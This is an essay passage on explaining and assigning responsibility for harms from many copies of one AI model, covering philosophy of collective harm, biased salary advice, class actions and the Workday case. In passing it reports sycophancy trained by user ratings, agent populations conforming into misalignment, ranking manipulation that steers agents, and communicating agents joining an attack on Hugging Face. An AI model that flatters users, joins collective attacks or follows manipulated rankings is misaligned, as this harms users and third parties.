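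Pierucci and colleagues present this as a mechanism for herding, in which agents converge on the same items because of what others do. But much of the pattern may be a shared habit, like the preference for the top name in Bin Tareaf's naming game. With the order reshuffled each time, the habit alone wouldn't lead agents to the same items, but it would on a platform that showed everyone the same ranking. Explaining the convergence would then require both the habit and the ranking. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker could direct the agents' attention by manipulating the ranking.

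Keith Sawyer's objection to individualism relies on *multiple realisability*, an idea he took from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work on psychology. A property is multiply realisable if many different arrangements of parts can produce it. Members of a church, for example, can keep it going with countless combinations of beliefs and habits. If those combinations have nothing useful in common, no manageable law about individuals can replace a law about churches. Sawyer accepts that only individuals and their interactions exist, and objects to individualism only as a method of explanation.

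The argument from multiple realisability is weaker for copies of one model, because a single fault in the weights can explain why a thousand instances all tell women to ask for less. A thousand human advisers who did the same might each have a different reason, and a generalisation about the profession could then be the only simple explanation. The argument applies again if several models have learned the same bias in different ways, or if different deployers' instructions produce it.

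In *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992), Jackson and Pettit question the assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better, other things being equal. They defend what they call *program explanation*, which names a condition that ensures there will be some cause of the event, even if that cause isn't the one that actually operated. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) illustrates this with a forest fire after a long drought. The drought created conditions in which many different events could have lit the fire, though it didn't light the fire itself.

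Suppose a nurse gets a low figure from one app because the model misjudges records like hers. Her conversation with the app is the immediate cause of the bad advice. But switching off the instance that advised her might not have helped, because she might have opened another app that ran the same model and received the same figure. The model's presence in every product is therefore a program explanation of the bad advice.

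List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, try to reconcile the two sides. They accept that political phenomena result from what individuals think and do, but argue that we need a higher-level explanation when a regularity would survive changes in how individuals bring it about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, they require three things:

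- The system has both lower-level and higher-level descriptions, such as individual attitudes and national institutions.
- Many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property.
- The higher-level property has the same effects whichever arrangement produces it.

One of their examples is the hypothesis that democracies don't go to war with each other. Citizens and officials can make a country democratic in so many ways that no description of particular people would capture the pattern.

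These conditions suggest a practical test for copies. An investigator can replace some of the instances, users or models while keeping the larger pattern the same. If the harm continues, the larger pattern is probably the better explanation. If it stops, the explanation needs to include whatever the investigator replaced.

### Three readings of a population of copies

These arguments suggest three ways to decide who or what the relevant individuals are. All three are inferences from the debate, and none of its participants defends them.

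On the *model reading*, a million instances are one individual acting in a million situations. Biased advice in a thousand products then comes from something more like one adviser with a thousand clients than a thousand advisers who agree, and the remedy should be to change the weights. One difficulty is that users never deal with the weights alone. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states, "Though models may think, only systems behave," and warns that explanations of a model's internal workings have limited power when the relation between the model and the surrounding system is complex.

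The *human reading* treats AI as part of the situation in which people act. The individuals are the developers who trained the model, the deployers who wrote its instructions and the users who followed its advice. This reading stays closest to Weber, since all of them have motives we can understand. The harm should stop when the right people make different decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* gives this approach some support. It criticises several AI risk management frameworks for focusing too narrowly on technical systems, often on models specifically, and says that technical testing and fixes alone cannot deal with real-world harms.

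On the *deployment reading*, some harms depend on how instances are distributed and connected, so neither a description of the model nor a description of each person's decision is enough to explain them. Changing a model's market share, or the connections between instances, should reduce the harm even if all weights and instructions stay the same. Neumann and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* that effects can compound as one component of an AI supply chain passes its output to the next. They want auditors to examine whole systems as well as models.

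*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning that a guarantee about how each model behaves doesn't carry over to a group of them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can push populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. One such case is enough to refute a general guarantee that individually aligned agents will form an aligned population. Changing the individual models could still help, since a different model might conform less or start from a better position.

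### Biased salary advice in a thousand products

To see how the readings differ, suppose all thousand products run model A. Each product advises 500 female nurses and 500 female accountants a year, and together they advise every woman who applies for a job in either occupation. A "low figure" is one below what the model would give a man with the same record. All the numbers are invented.

With ordinary instructions, model A gives a low figure to 20% of the nurses and none of the accountants. A hundred deployers have told it to start from the user's current pay, which carries any past underpayment into the new figure. This instruction raises the share who get a low figure by 40 percentage points in each occupation. Every woman asks for the figure she gets. If more than 15% of the women in an occupation ask for too little, employers lower their opening offers to all women in that occupation.

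The investigator can try one change at a time. In the last change, half of the products switch to model B, which has the opposite fault. It gives a low figure to 20% of the accountants and none of the nurses, and the instruction affects it the same way.

| Change | Nurses given a low figure | Accountants given a low figure | Total | Where employers lower their offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 (24%) | 20,000 (4%) | 140,000 | Nursing |
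| Correct the answer of one instance | 119,999 (24%) | 20,000 (4%) | 139,999 | Nursing |
| Retrain the model to remove its own fault | 20,000 (4%) | 20,000 (4%) | 40,000 | Neither |
| Delete the hundred deployers' instruction | 100,000 (20%) | 0 | 100,000 | Nursing |
| Move half of the products to model B | 70,000 (14%) | 70,000 (14%) | 140,000 | Neither |

Correcting one instance helps one nurse but doesn't change the wider pattern. The model best explains the total number of low figures, because retraining it removes 100,000 of the 140,000. But retraining leaves the other 40,000, including every case among accountants. Those depend on the instruction, and a hundred deployers could prevent them without the developer's help.

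The results are different for employers' offers. The 380,000 nurses who received a sound figure also get lower opening offers, because so many others asked for too little. Deleting the instruction doesn't prevent this, since 20% of nurses would still ask for too little. Moving half of the products to model B does prevent it, even though just as many women receive a low figure. This supports the deployment reading, because the fall in offers depends on the concentration of bad advice as well as the amount.

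List and Spiekermann's test can separate the question of which occupation loses offers from the question of why any occupation does. If all thousand products used model B, offers would fall in accounting instead of nursing, so the model's weights explain which occupation loses offers. But offers would fall in some occupation whichever of the two models all the products used. The explanation of why any occupation loses offers should therefore include the fact that one model, with a fault concentrated in one occupation, supplies the whole market.

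An individualist could reply that each woman's request and each employer's response still add up to the fall in offers. Watkins would allow this, since he included relations between individuals in his rock-bottom explanations. But the explanation would have to include how many requests came from each occupation, and those numbers are the pattern of deployment. It would also contain much unnecessary detail. Any 75,001 nurses asking for too little would have the same effect, so it doesn't matter which nurses they were or which instances advised them.

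The human reading has a different problem, which is that any result would count in its favor. People would have to make every change in the table, since the developer retrains the model and deployers delete the instruction and decide whether to switch to model B. Lukes makes a similar complaint about individualism, that it becomes harmless but pointless once fully social descriptions are allowed. The human reading is useful in choosing a remedy only if it specifies whose decision would make a difference. It can then help explain things that the other readings leave out, such as why a hundred deployers all thought it sensible to start from current pay.

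The result for market share is fragile. If employers reacted at 10% instead of 15%, moving half of the products to model B would lead them to lower their offers in both occupations. The result also depends on model B having a different fault. If B had the same fault as A, the move would change nothing, and 24% of nurses would still ask for too little. This is a serious possibility because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers.

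Market share is also the hardest of these changes to test. An investigator can rerun recorded conversations with new weights or without an instruction, but can't rerun a labour market. The best evidence might come from comparing occupations or regions where the model's share differs. These may also differ in other ways, such as union strength, so the comparison would need the same care as any other estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

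Researchers can vary the rules and the models separately in simulated populations. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) describes games in which AI agents had to jointly meet a funding threshold under five different rules about consequences. Seven model populations faced the same 228 situations under every rule, for a total of 33,924 games.

Which rules were dangerous depended on the population. Under one rule, Gemini 3 Pro's games collapsed at middling stakes, while five other populations almost never failed. A rule that looks safest with one model may therefore be a poor choice with another. But some findings held in all seven populations. Another of the five rules was never decisively the safest. Agents tended to target whoever stood out under the rule, and in failed games they reasoned about this targeting instead of about reaching the threshold.

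By List and Spiekermann's test, an explanation of the collapse under Gemini 3 Pro has to mention the model, and an explanation of the targeting has to mention the rules, at least for the seven populations tested. Agents in the games affected one another directly, whereas users of salary products mostly have separate conversations, so the games support the method of changing one thing at a time more than any particular conclusion about biased advice.

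## Moral responsibility when each contribution is small

The changes tried in the salary example show who could have prevented the harm, but not who deserves blame for it. Philosophers disagree about how to infer blame from the ability to prevent harm when very many people each contribute a little, and some think that most contributors do nothing wrong.

### Many hands

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone morally responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. The best-known statement of it, Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), concerns governments. Thompson argues that two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the government as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to judge each official separately, by what that person caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

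Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. According to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), she argued that this is one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it.

AI projects involve even more people, because developers often reuse other people's datasets and pre-trained models. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* sets out arguments for and against blaming a whole team or organisation. The philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, and blaming a group may also let its members off too lightly. But even if we can't trace a system's overall behaviour to one person, we can hold particular people responsible for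 documenting the data, checking a reused model or assessing the risks.

In Thompson's problem of many hands, the hands are the people involved, and copying a model doesn't add any. Different staff at OpenAI presumably designed the reward for thumbs-up ratings, ran the tests and approved the GPT-4o update. An investigator following Thompson's approach would ask what each of them did and knew, and would question the same people whether the update had gone to 500 users or 500 million.

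### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard example of a serious harm made up of contributions that each seem harmless. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a version in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. When every switch is on, the victim is in agony, but each switch raises the current so slightly that he can't feel the difference. If 777 switches are already on, the next person can apparently truthfully say that flipping one more won't make the victim feel any worse.

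One response is to hold each torturer responsible for a thousandth of the agony. Kagan rejects this because a person's share of a result doesn't measure the difference they made. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If the credit is split equally, each person is credited with saving five lives, so the fifth could justify joining in instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die.

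Kagan's answer begins with cases in which a single act can trigger a large harm. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads to the rearing and slaughter of 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one expected death. Kagan concludes that anyone who thinks a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it should not buy one. But if the customer knows that there will be exactly 66 other sales that day, and so that a 67th will make no difference, Kagan accepts that buying the chicken does no harm.

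He then argues that the torture machine must work in the same way. If we asked the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he would say no with all the switches off and yes with all of them on. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, his answer could never change. At least one switch must therefore make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who flips it.

This shows that the victim's answers must change at some point, but it's less clear that his pain must. Near the borderline, he might hesitate and describe the same feeling in two ways. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) describes a possibility from Julia Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan, that large changes in the current might affect pain while small ones don't, with no exact point at which the pain increases. If so, no torturer has even a small chance of making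 the victim's pain worse.

### A Sunday drive

The same puzzle arises over climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to reduce their emissions and finds none that he thinks defensible. His example is a Sunday drive, purely for fun, in a car that uses a lot of petrol. According to Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018), he and Ewan Kingston argued similarly in 2018 that people are not morally required to give up a reasonable amount of driving for pleasure, though doing so may be virtuous.

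On Kagan's approach, the drive might push emissions past a threshold and cause a disaster. Budolfson (2018) disputes this sort of answer in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*. Someone may have good reason to believe they are nowhere near a threshold, for example because a supply chain has enough slack to absorb one purchase. And even if one driver stayed at home, other people's emissions would carry the world past a climate threshold an instant later.

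In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky accepts that a drive has some tiny chance of doing harm, but argues that expected value still gives the wrong answers. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and heats an indoor pool, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can produce as much carbon and pleasure as one of Lavish's. If the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong, but if it is large enough, Green's rare trip is wrong too. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible.

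The doctoral thesis *The Morality of Collective Harm* proposes that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Katz similarly argues that buying a product contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing even when so many other people buy it that one purchase makes no difference. On these views, the fact that the harm would have happened anyway doesn't excuse a torturer who contributed to it.

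### One update and 100 million users

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer releases an update that reaches 100 million users and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. For simplicity, the chances are independent, and nobody would be injured without the update.

| Decision | People exposed | Expected victims | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the update | 100,000,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |
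| A large deployer adopts it | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| A medium-sized deployer adopts it | 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| A small clinic adopts it | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| One person uses it | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

The developer can't say that releasing the update makes no difference, because it expects the release to lead to about a hundred more injuries. This conclusion doesn't depend on Kagan's argument about thresholds. It also doesn't depend on whether imperceptible harms count, because each victim's injury is serious.

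If a developer had kept the earlier version of its model, most of its users would probably have stayed. This weakens the defence that they would otherwise have gone to a rival with an equally dangerous model. A better defence would be that the update prevents more injuries than it causes. If it also spares 400 people whom the earlier version would have injured, releasing it reduces the total by 300. The developer would still have to explain why it couldn't have kept the improvement without the fault.

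In a private chat, the risk falls on the user, who is more like the torturers' victim than one of the torturers. The puzzle applies to users only when their choices affect other people. For example, if one more car on the crowded side road delays each of the other 4,999 drivers by half a second, the total delay is about 42 minutes, though none of them would notice. Similarly, a single thumbs up could hardly have changed GPT-4o's training, but together users' ratings rewarded flattery and helped make the model sycophantic. Sinnott-Armstrong's reasoning suggests that no individual rater did wrong, while Nefsky's suggests that each may have helped cause the harm. Either way, a user who didn't know how OpenAI would use the rating has a good excuse.

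How much a deployer can reasonably spend on testing an update depends on its size. The risk to each user is the same in a clinic as in a large company, so if the update's risks outweigh its benefits for one user, they do for all of them. But suppose a $100,000 test would halve the risk. It would cost the developer $2,000 for each injury prevented, the large company $20,000 and the clinic $100 million. A clinic that relies on the developer's testing may therefore be acting reasonably, while a company with ten million users probably isn't if it does no testing of its own.

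Deployers face a version of the torturers' puzzle when the harm depends on how many of them choose the same model. In the salary example, moving one product from model A to model B lowers the share of nurses who ask for too little by only 0.02 percentage points. Employers offer nurses less until 450 products have moved. If a deployer thinks the number of others moving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 499, it has a 1 in 500 chance of making the decisive move, which would restore the offers of 500,000 nurses. Its move would restore the offers of 1,000 nurses in expectation, which is a good reason to move. But if the deployer learns that only ten others are moving, it can be almost certain that its move won't affect offers, as Budolfson's objection suggests. And if more than 550 move, employers will lower accountants' offers instead.

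Kahn's account fits this case better than it fits the developer's update. She calls a harm *essentially aggregative* if it results from uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongs attributable to the individual acts. She argues that contributors to such harms have a duty to help set up an authority that can prevent them, and that if serious harm is imminent, they should also hold back in the meantime if this could help. Deployers of salary products could ask a regulator to monitor how much of the market uses each model, which would be more reliable than each deployer guessing what the others will do.

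### What one instance contributes

How much responsibility we measure for a single instance depends on what we imagine changing. Suppose an instance has told a user to stop taking drug A, and the model gives this dangerous advice in 30% of the 200,000 conversations about the drug each year.

| Imagined change | Dangerous replies prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| Nobody answers this user | 1 |
| Another instance answers the same message | 0.7 |
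| The instance runs on weights without the fault | 60,000 |

The figure in the second row is less than one because the replacement has the same 30% chance of giving the dangerous advice. If the model always gave it, replacing any one instance would prevent nothing. The instances' contributions would then add up to zero, even though all 200,000 users would have received dangerous advice. The figure in the third row is large because correcting the shared weights corrects every instance.

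When a fault is very rare, a replacement instance would almost certainly have answered safely, so the contribution of the instance that failed is close to one. But that instance had the same dispositions as others that answered the same message safely, and differed only in the random choice of words. If blame depends on character or judgment, this difference gives us no reason to blame one instance more than another. We can measure the effect of the decision to release the model much more clearly.

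### A gap in responsibility, or too much of it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for what they can control and foresee, but the makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does. If nobody meets these conditions, nobody seems to be responsible for any harm the machine causes.

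Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), claims that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a lack of it. His argument concerns *answerability*, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to account for their conduct. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

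Kiener adapts an example from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to shrug and walk away. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if all he can say is that he took every care. Kiener treats this duty to answer as the best explanation of our reactions to the case and doesn't claim to have proved it.

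He then considers a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road seems clear, and it misclassifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Both people are answerable because each contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes. So are any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer but doesn't remove it.

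The abundance creates its own dilemma, because questioning everyone is impractical and picking a few people arbitrarily is unjust. The dilemma seems less serious for harms from many copies of one model. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. An investigator who knows how many cases each party could have prevented has a reason to start with the developer or a large deployer, so the choice need not be arbitrary.

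His treatment of backup causes also helps assign responsibility when copies of one model are deployed in parallel. If one person causes a harm that someone else stood ready to cause, only the first is answerable for it. Suppose a nurse gets bad salary advice from one app and would have got the same advice from another. The second app's deployer isn't answerable for advice it never gave. But if the same developer supplied the model to both apps, the developer can't excuse itself by saying the nurse would have received the advice anyway, since its own model would have given it.

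Other philosophers deny that the lorry driver is morally responsible. David Shoemaker, for example, ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment, and the driver's judgment was sound. Critics can also say that Kiener fills the wrong gap, because victims may want someone to blame. Kiener replies that a fair practice of demanding answers may leave no need for blame, though blame remains appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This reply may not satisfy someone whose child followed a chatbot's advice and died, particularly if the developer explains fully but changes nothing.

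Kahn holds that essentially aggregative harms leave a responsibility gap, because we can't hold any contributor responsible for the whole outcome. This is compatible with Kiener's view if each of a thousand deployers is answerable for their own choice but none is to blame for the total harm.

Kiener's view also requires someone to whom the answer is owed, and we may not know who that is when the harm is aggregate. In the earlier example of depression among chatbot users, 566 of 3,396 cases were excess, but there was no way to tell which ones. The developer could answer to all 3,396 people, including the 2,830 or so who might have become depressed anyway. This seems reasonable because an explanation takes little effort. Full compensation for all of them would be much harder to justify.

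### What a developer could foresee

A developer can be answerable in Kiener's sense for a harm that it couldn't foresee, but we usually blame people only for what they knew or should have known. Large numbers make this condition easier to meet. In the illustration, a developer that knew the one-in-a-million risk could have been practically certain that there would be victims, even though it couldn't have identified any of them in advance.

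The developer usually doesn't know the rate, and a test that finds no injuries doesn't rule out a large total. If a test on a million users finds none, the update could still injure as many as 300 people among 100 million. To rule out more than ten injuries, the developer would have to test the update on about 30 million people, nearly a third of its users. A test that finds no injuries is therefore a poor basis for claiming that nobody could have expected harm.

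The same goes for the excuse that bugs are unavoidable. A developer that believes this expects some faults to get through and knows roughly how many people will be exposed to them. So we can ask whether it released the update in stages, watched for injuries and prepared a way to reverse it. If the developer released the illustrative update to a million people first and found the fault before going further, the expected number of injuries would be one instead of a hundred.

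The harm could be very difficult to detect. If 100 users in a million normally suffer the same injury each year for other reasons, a full release to 100 million users would raise the total from 10,000 cases to about 10,100. Such a total normally varies at random by about 100 either way, so the extra cases would be almost impossible to detect even after everyone had the update. The developer would learn very little from statistics on outcomes and would have to look for dangerous replies in the conversations themselves.

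Looking for aggregate harms requires some idea of what could go wrong. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about it, which was a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone foresaw the harm. A developer that made the same mistake today would have much less excuse, because OpenAI has published an account of what happened. Likewise, once a developer has reliable evidence of an injury rate, it can no longer plead ignorance, and keeping the update in use is a new decision.

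Different parties can foresee different harms because they know different facts. A deployer knows its own instructions and customers, and may be the only party that could have predicted their combined effect. It usually can't see how many competitors have chosen the same model. The developer often can, at least for products that run on its own servers, so it is better able to foresee that one fault would affect a whole market. Harm from interaction between instances is harder for either party to predict from tests of single instances. But a developer that sells teams of communicating agents knows that they will communicate, so it has little excuse for testing them only in isolation.

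### Could the copies be responsible as a group?

If a million copies do harm together, perhaps the population of copies is itself an agent that we could hold responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives the standard conditions for a group of people to count as an agent. The group must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both when the world doesn't match what it wants. A company can meet these conditions because its reports and accounts represent its situation, its policies state its aims, and its staff act on both.

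To be responsible, a group agent must face a choice between right and wrong or better and worse, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

In a 2021 article, List extended the comparison to AI, tentatively arguing that AI systems, like companies, could qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He also suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or if someone else has taken on the liability. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues similarly expect that AI agents could form group agents, as people do in corporations, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. They note that the members may be copies of one model, which could make it easier for them to agree.

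Copies without shared memory or messages fail List and Pettit's basic conditions for agency as a group. If one instance learns from a user that its advice about drug A is dangerous and changes that advice, the other instances carry on as before. They have the same dispositions, but the population has no shared representation that one instance can update for the rest. The population also can't notice that 60,000 people have received the advice and decide to stop. A million copies of a medical handbook with the same mistake would not be an agent either, though a single instance, unlike a single handbook, might be one.

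This suggests a two-part test. An investigator can give one instance important information and check whether the others act on it, then give different instances conflicting aims and check whether the population settles on one of them. Isolated copies would fail both parts. Copies with a shared notebook might pass the first, and copies that also had a procedure for making joint decisions might pass the second.

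Communication alone doesn't establish group agency. Only about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were communicating joined the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't rule out group agency, since companies also act without every employee taking part, but an investigator would need to find out whether any common procedure had committed the group to the attack. The agents might instead have joined one by one, like people joining a riot.

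Even if connected copies passed these tests, they would also need moral understanding and control to be held responsible. Arbel and colleagues' algorithmic corporation is meant to avoid that question by giving the group assets that a court can seize. For isolated copies of a chatbot, the developer is usually the one that can see the total harm, judge whether it is acceptable and change the behaviour of every instance. The developer is also a company with staff, records and decision-making procedures, so it already meets List and Pettit's conditions.

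## Proving a group harm in court

In the earlier example of chatbot users with depression, 566 of the 3,396 cases were excess, but nothing distinguished them from the rest. If all 3,396 people sued the developer separately with no other evidence, each would probably lose. An American civil court normally requires a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and on these figures the chance is about one in six.

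Lawyers distinguish *general causation*, whether an exposure can cause a type of harm, from *specific causation*, whether it caused a particular person's harm. Good population data could prove general causation here without enabling any of the 3,396 people to prove specific causation. The table shows how the usual rule would work at different relative risks, assuming that 1,000 users would have become ill anyway and that statistics were the only evidence.

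| Relative risk | Total cases | Excess cases | Chance that a given case is excess | Claimants who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1,900 | 900 | 47% | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 52% | 2,100 |
| 3.0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 3,000 |

Some American courts have treated a relative risk of two as the threshold for proving causation. Under that rule, a developer whose chatbot nearly doubles the risk pays nothing, while one whose chatbot slightly more than doubles it pays for almost twice as many cases as the chatbot caused.

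Chatbot users have an advantage over people exposed to a chemical, because a transcript may record exactly what the chatbot told them. Someone who stopped taking a drug on the chatbot's advice and had a seizure two days later has a much stronger case than average. A transcript is less helpful when depression developed over months, and it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

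### Unknown producers and unknown victims

American courts have relaxed the rules of causation for a different problem, in which the plaintiff can't identify the company whose product harmed her. Judith Sindell believed she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. If she proved the rest of her case, each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

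This rule is called *market-share liability*. If 1,000 women each win a case like Sindell's, a company with 40% of the market pays 40% of each woman's damages. Its total bill is about the same as if it had paid full damages to the 400 women it probably injured.

*Sindell* is hard to extend to harms from one AI model, because everyone may know who made the model but not whom it harmed. If a woman proved that DES had caused her cancer, one of its makers had harmed her and owed her full compensation. But about 2,830 of the 3,396 people with depression might have become ill without the chatbot, and dividing damages between companies cannot identify them.

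### Paying every claimant a share

For mass injuries of this kind, the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed what is now usually called *proportional liability*. A court would set damages for the total harm and divide them among everyone who might be a victim. If each case of depression were valued at $60,000, the developer would pay about $34 million for 566 cases, and each of the 3,396 claimants would receive $10,000. The developer would have a reason to spend up to $34 million on preventing the harm, whereas under the usual rule it would have none.

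One objection is that every claimant gets the wrong amount. The real victims get a sixth of what they lost, and the other claimants get $10,000 for an illness the developer didn't cause. A defender can reply that the usual rule would give the victims nothing, but this supports the total payment better than it supports the way the court divides it.

The method also depends on an accurate estimate of relative risk. If the plausible range runs from 1.0 to 1.4, the fair share could be anywhere from zero to 29% of each person's loss. If the association isn't causal, a developer could pay millions for illness its system didn't cause.

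It is also unclear whether a developer should get credit for the people it helped. If the 566 is 766 cases caused minus 200 prevented, damages of $34 million would give the developer full credit for the 200. A surgeon who negligently injures one patient can't normally reduce the damages by pointing to another whose life he saved. But ignoring the benefits entirely could discourage a company from offering a service that does much more good than harm.

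People with strong evidence would presumably still want full compensation. Suppose 300 of the claimants have transcripts that prove their cases. If they win $60,000 each, only 266 excess cases remain among the other 3,096 people, so the fair payment to each of them falls to about $5,200. If the court still awarded them $10,000 each, the developer would pay twice for some of the harm.

Judges have so far been reluctant to adopt proportional liability for mass injuries, but legislators could include it in a new AI law. They could also avoid the causal question by banning the use of certain systems outright. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans in hiring. On that theory, every applicant who took the test has a claim, whether or not it affected the hiring decision. But a company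 could then owe money to a million people because of a system that changed the outcome for only a few hundred.

### One model and many different conversations

In a *class action*, a few claimants sue on behalf of a group. A judge must first certify the class. When the claim is for damages, the judge usually has to find that the questions common to the members outweigh those that differ between them.

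Many claims about AI would never reach court unless people sued as a group. If expert evidence about a model costs $300,000, nobody will sue alone for $10,000, but 3,396 people could split the cost at about $88 each.

A shared model makes it easier for plaintiffs to show that their claims raise common questions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions, and the majority saw no common reason behind them. If a single model had made those decisions, experts could have tested it for bias once, and the result would have been relevant to every woman's claim.

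Personalised output makes class certification harder. If an investment firm replaces a misleading leaflet with a chatbot, a million customers who would have read the same sentence each have a different conversation instead. Even two customers who type identical questions may get different advice. A judge who has to decide whether the firm deceived them may need to look at every conversation.

How much these differences matter depends on what the law requires claimants to prove. If an author claims that a developer illegally copied books to train a model, a search of the training data may settle whose books it used. If the author instead claims that the model's answers copy the books, someone may have to compare each answer with each book and check whether the user tricked the model into copying. Holding developers responsible for decisions made during training makes class actions easier because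 those decisions were the same for everyone.

Another way to handle individual differences is to rerun each person's case on a corrected model. If the faulty model rejected an applicant and the corrected one accepts her, that suggests the fault harmed her. But two fair models can be equally accurate overall and still produce different decisions in her case, so the choice of corrected model could determine who is compensated.

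Judges may also distrust the statistics. In *Dukes*, the majority rejected a plan to calculate damages from a sample of claims, calling it "Trial by Formula". But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let workers rely on a sample because each could have used it in an individual case.

Some injuries exist only for a group as a whole. Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on 50,000 small recipe websites. Removing all of the sites would make the model useless for cooking, but removing any one would leave the model just as good and the developer's profits unchanged, so no single owner can show that the developer profited from her recipes. American law has no general rule that lets a class win when none of its members could win alone, so the owners would need a new statute or a judge willing to treat their contributions as a whole.

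### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and other applicants allege *disparate impact*, meaning that the software disadvantages protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday calls the claims false and says its customers keep full control of hiring, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

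Disparate impact is a claim about rates, so it can be easier to prove for a group than for a person. Suppose a screening program passes 10% of younger applicants and 6% of equally qualified older ones. It rejects 940 of 1,000 older applicants, 40 of whom would have passed at the younger group's rate. These figures would make the bias clear, but each rejected applicant would have only about a 4% chance of being one of the 40.

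No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case against Workday in 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally approved a group claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue even though many of the applicants live outside the state. The applicants had alleged that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

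In September the applicants asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports that they argued the cost and complexity of the case would make individual suits unrealistic. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the age group. She is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments against a group case over three features, which compare CVs with job postings, measure how well an application fits a job, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features using different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In effect, Workday disputes that a single system acted on every applicant. Its lawyers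 say the issue is whether a group case can produce common answers, the test the Supreme Court used in *Dukes*.

If Workday is right about the features, Lin could still consider a narrower class for each one. The applicants would then need records showing whose applications each feature processed. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000.

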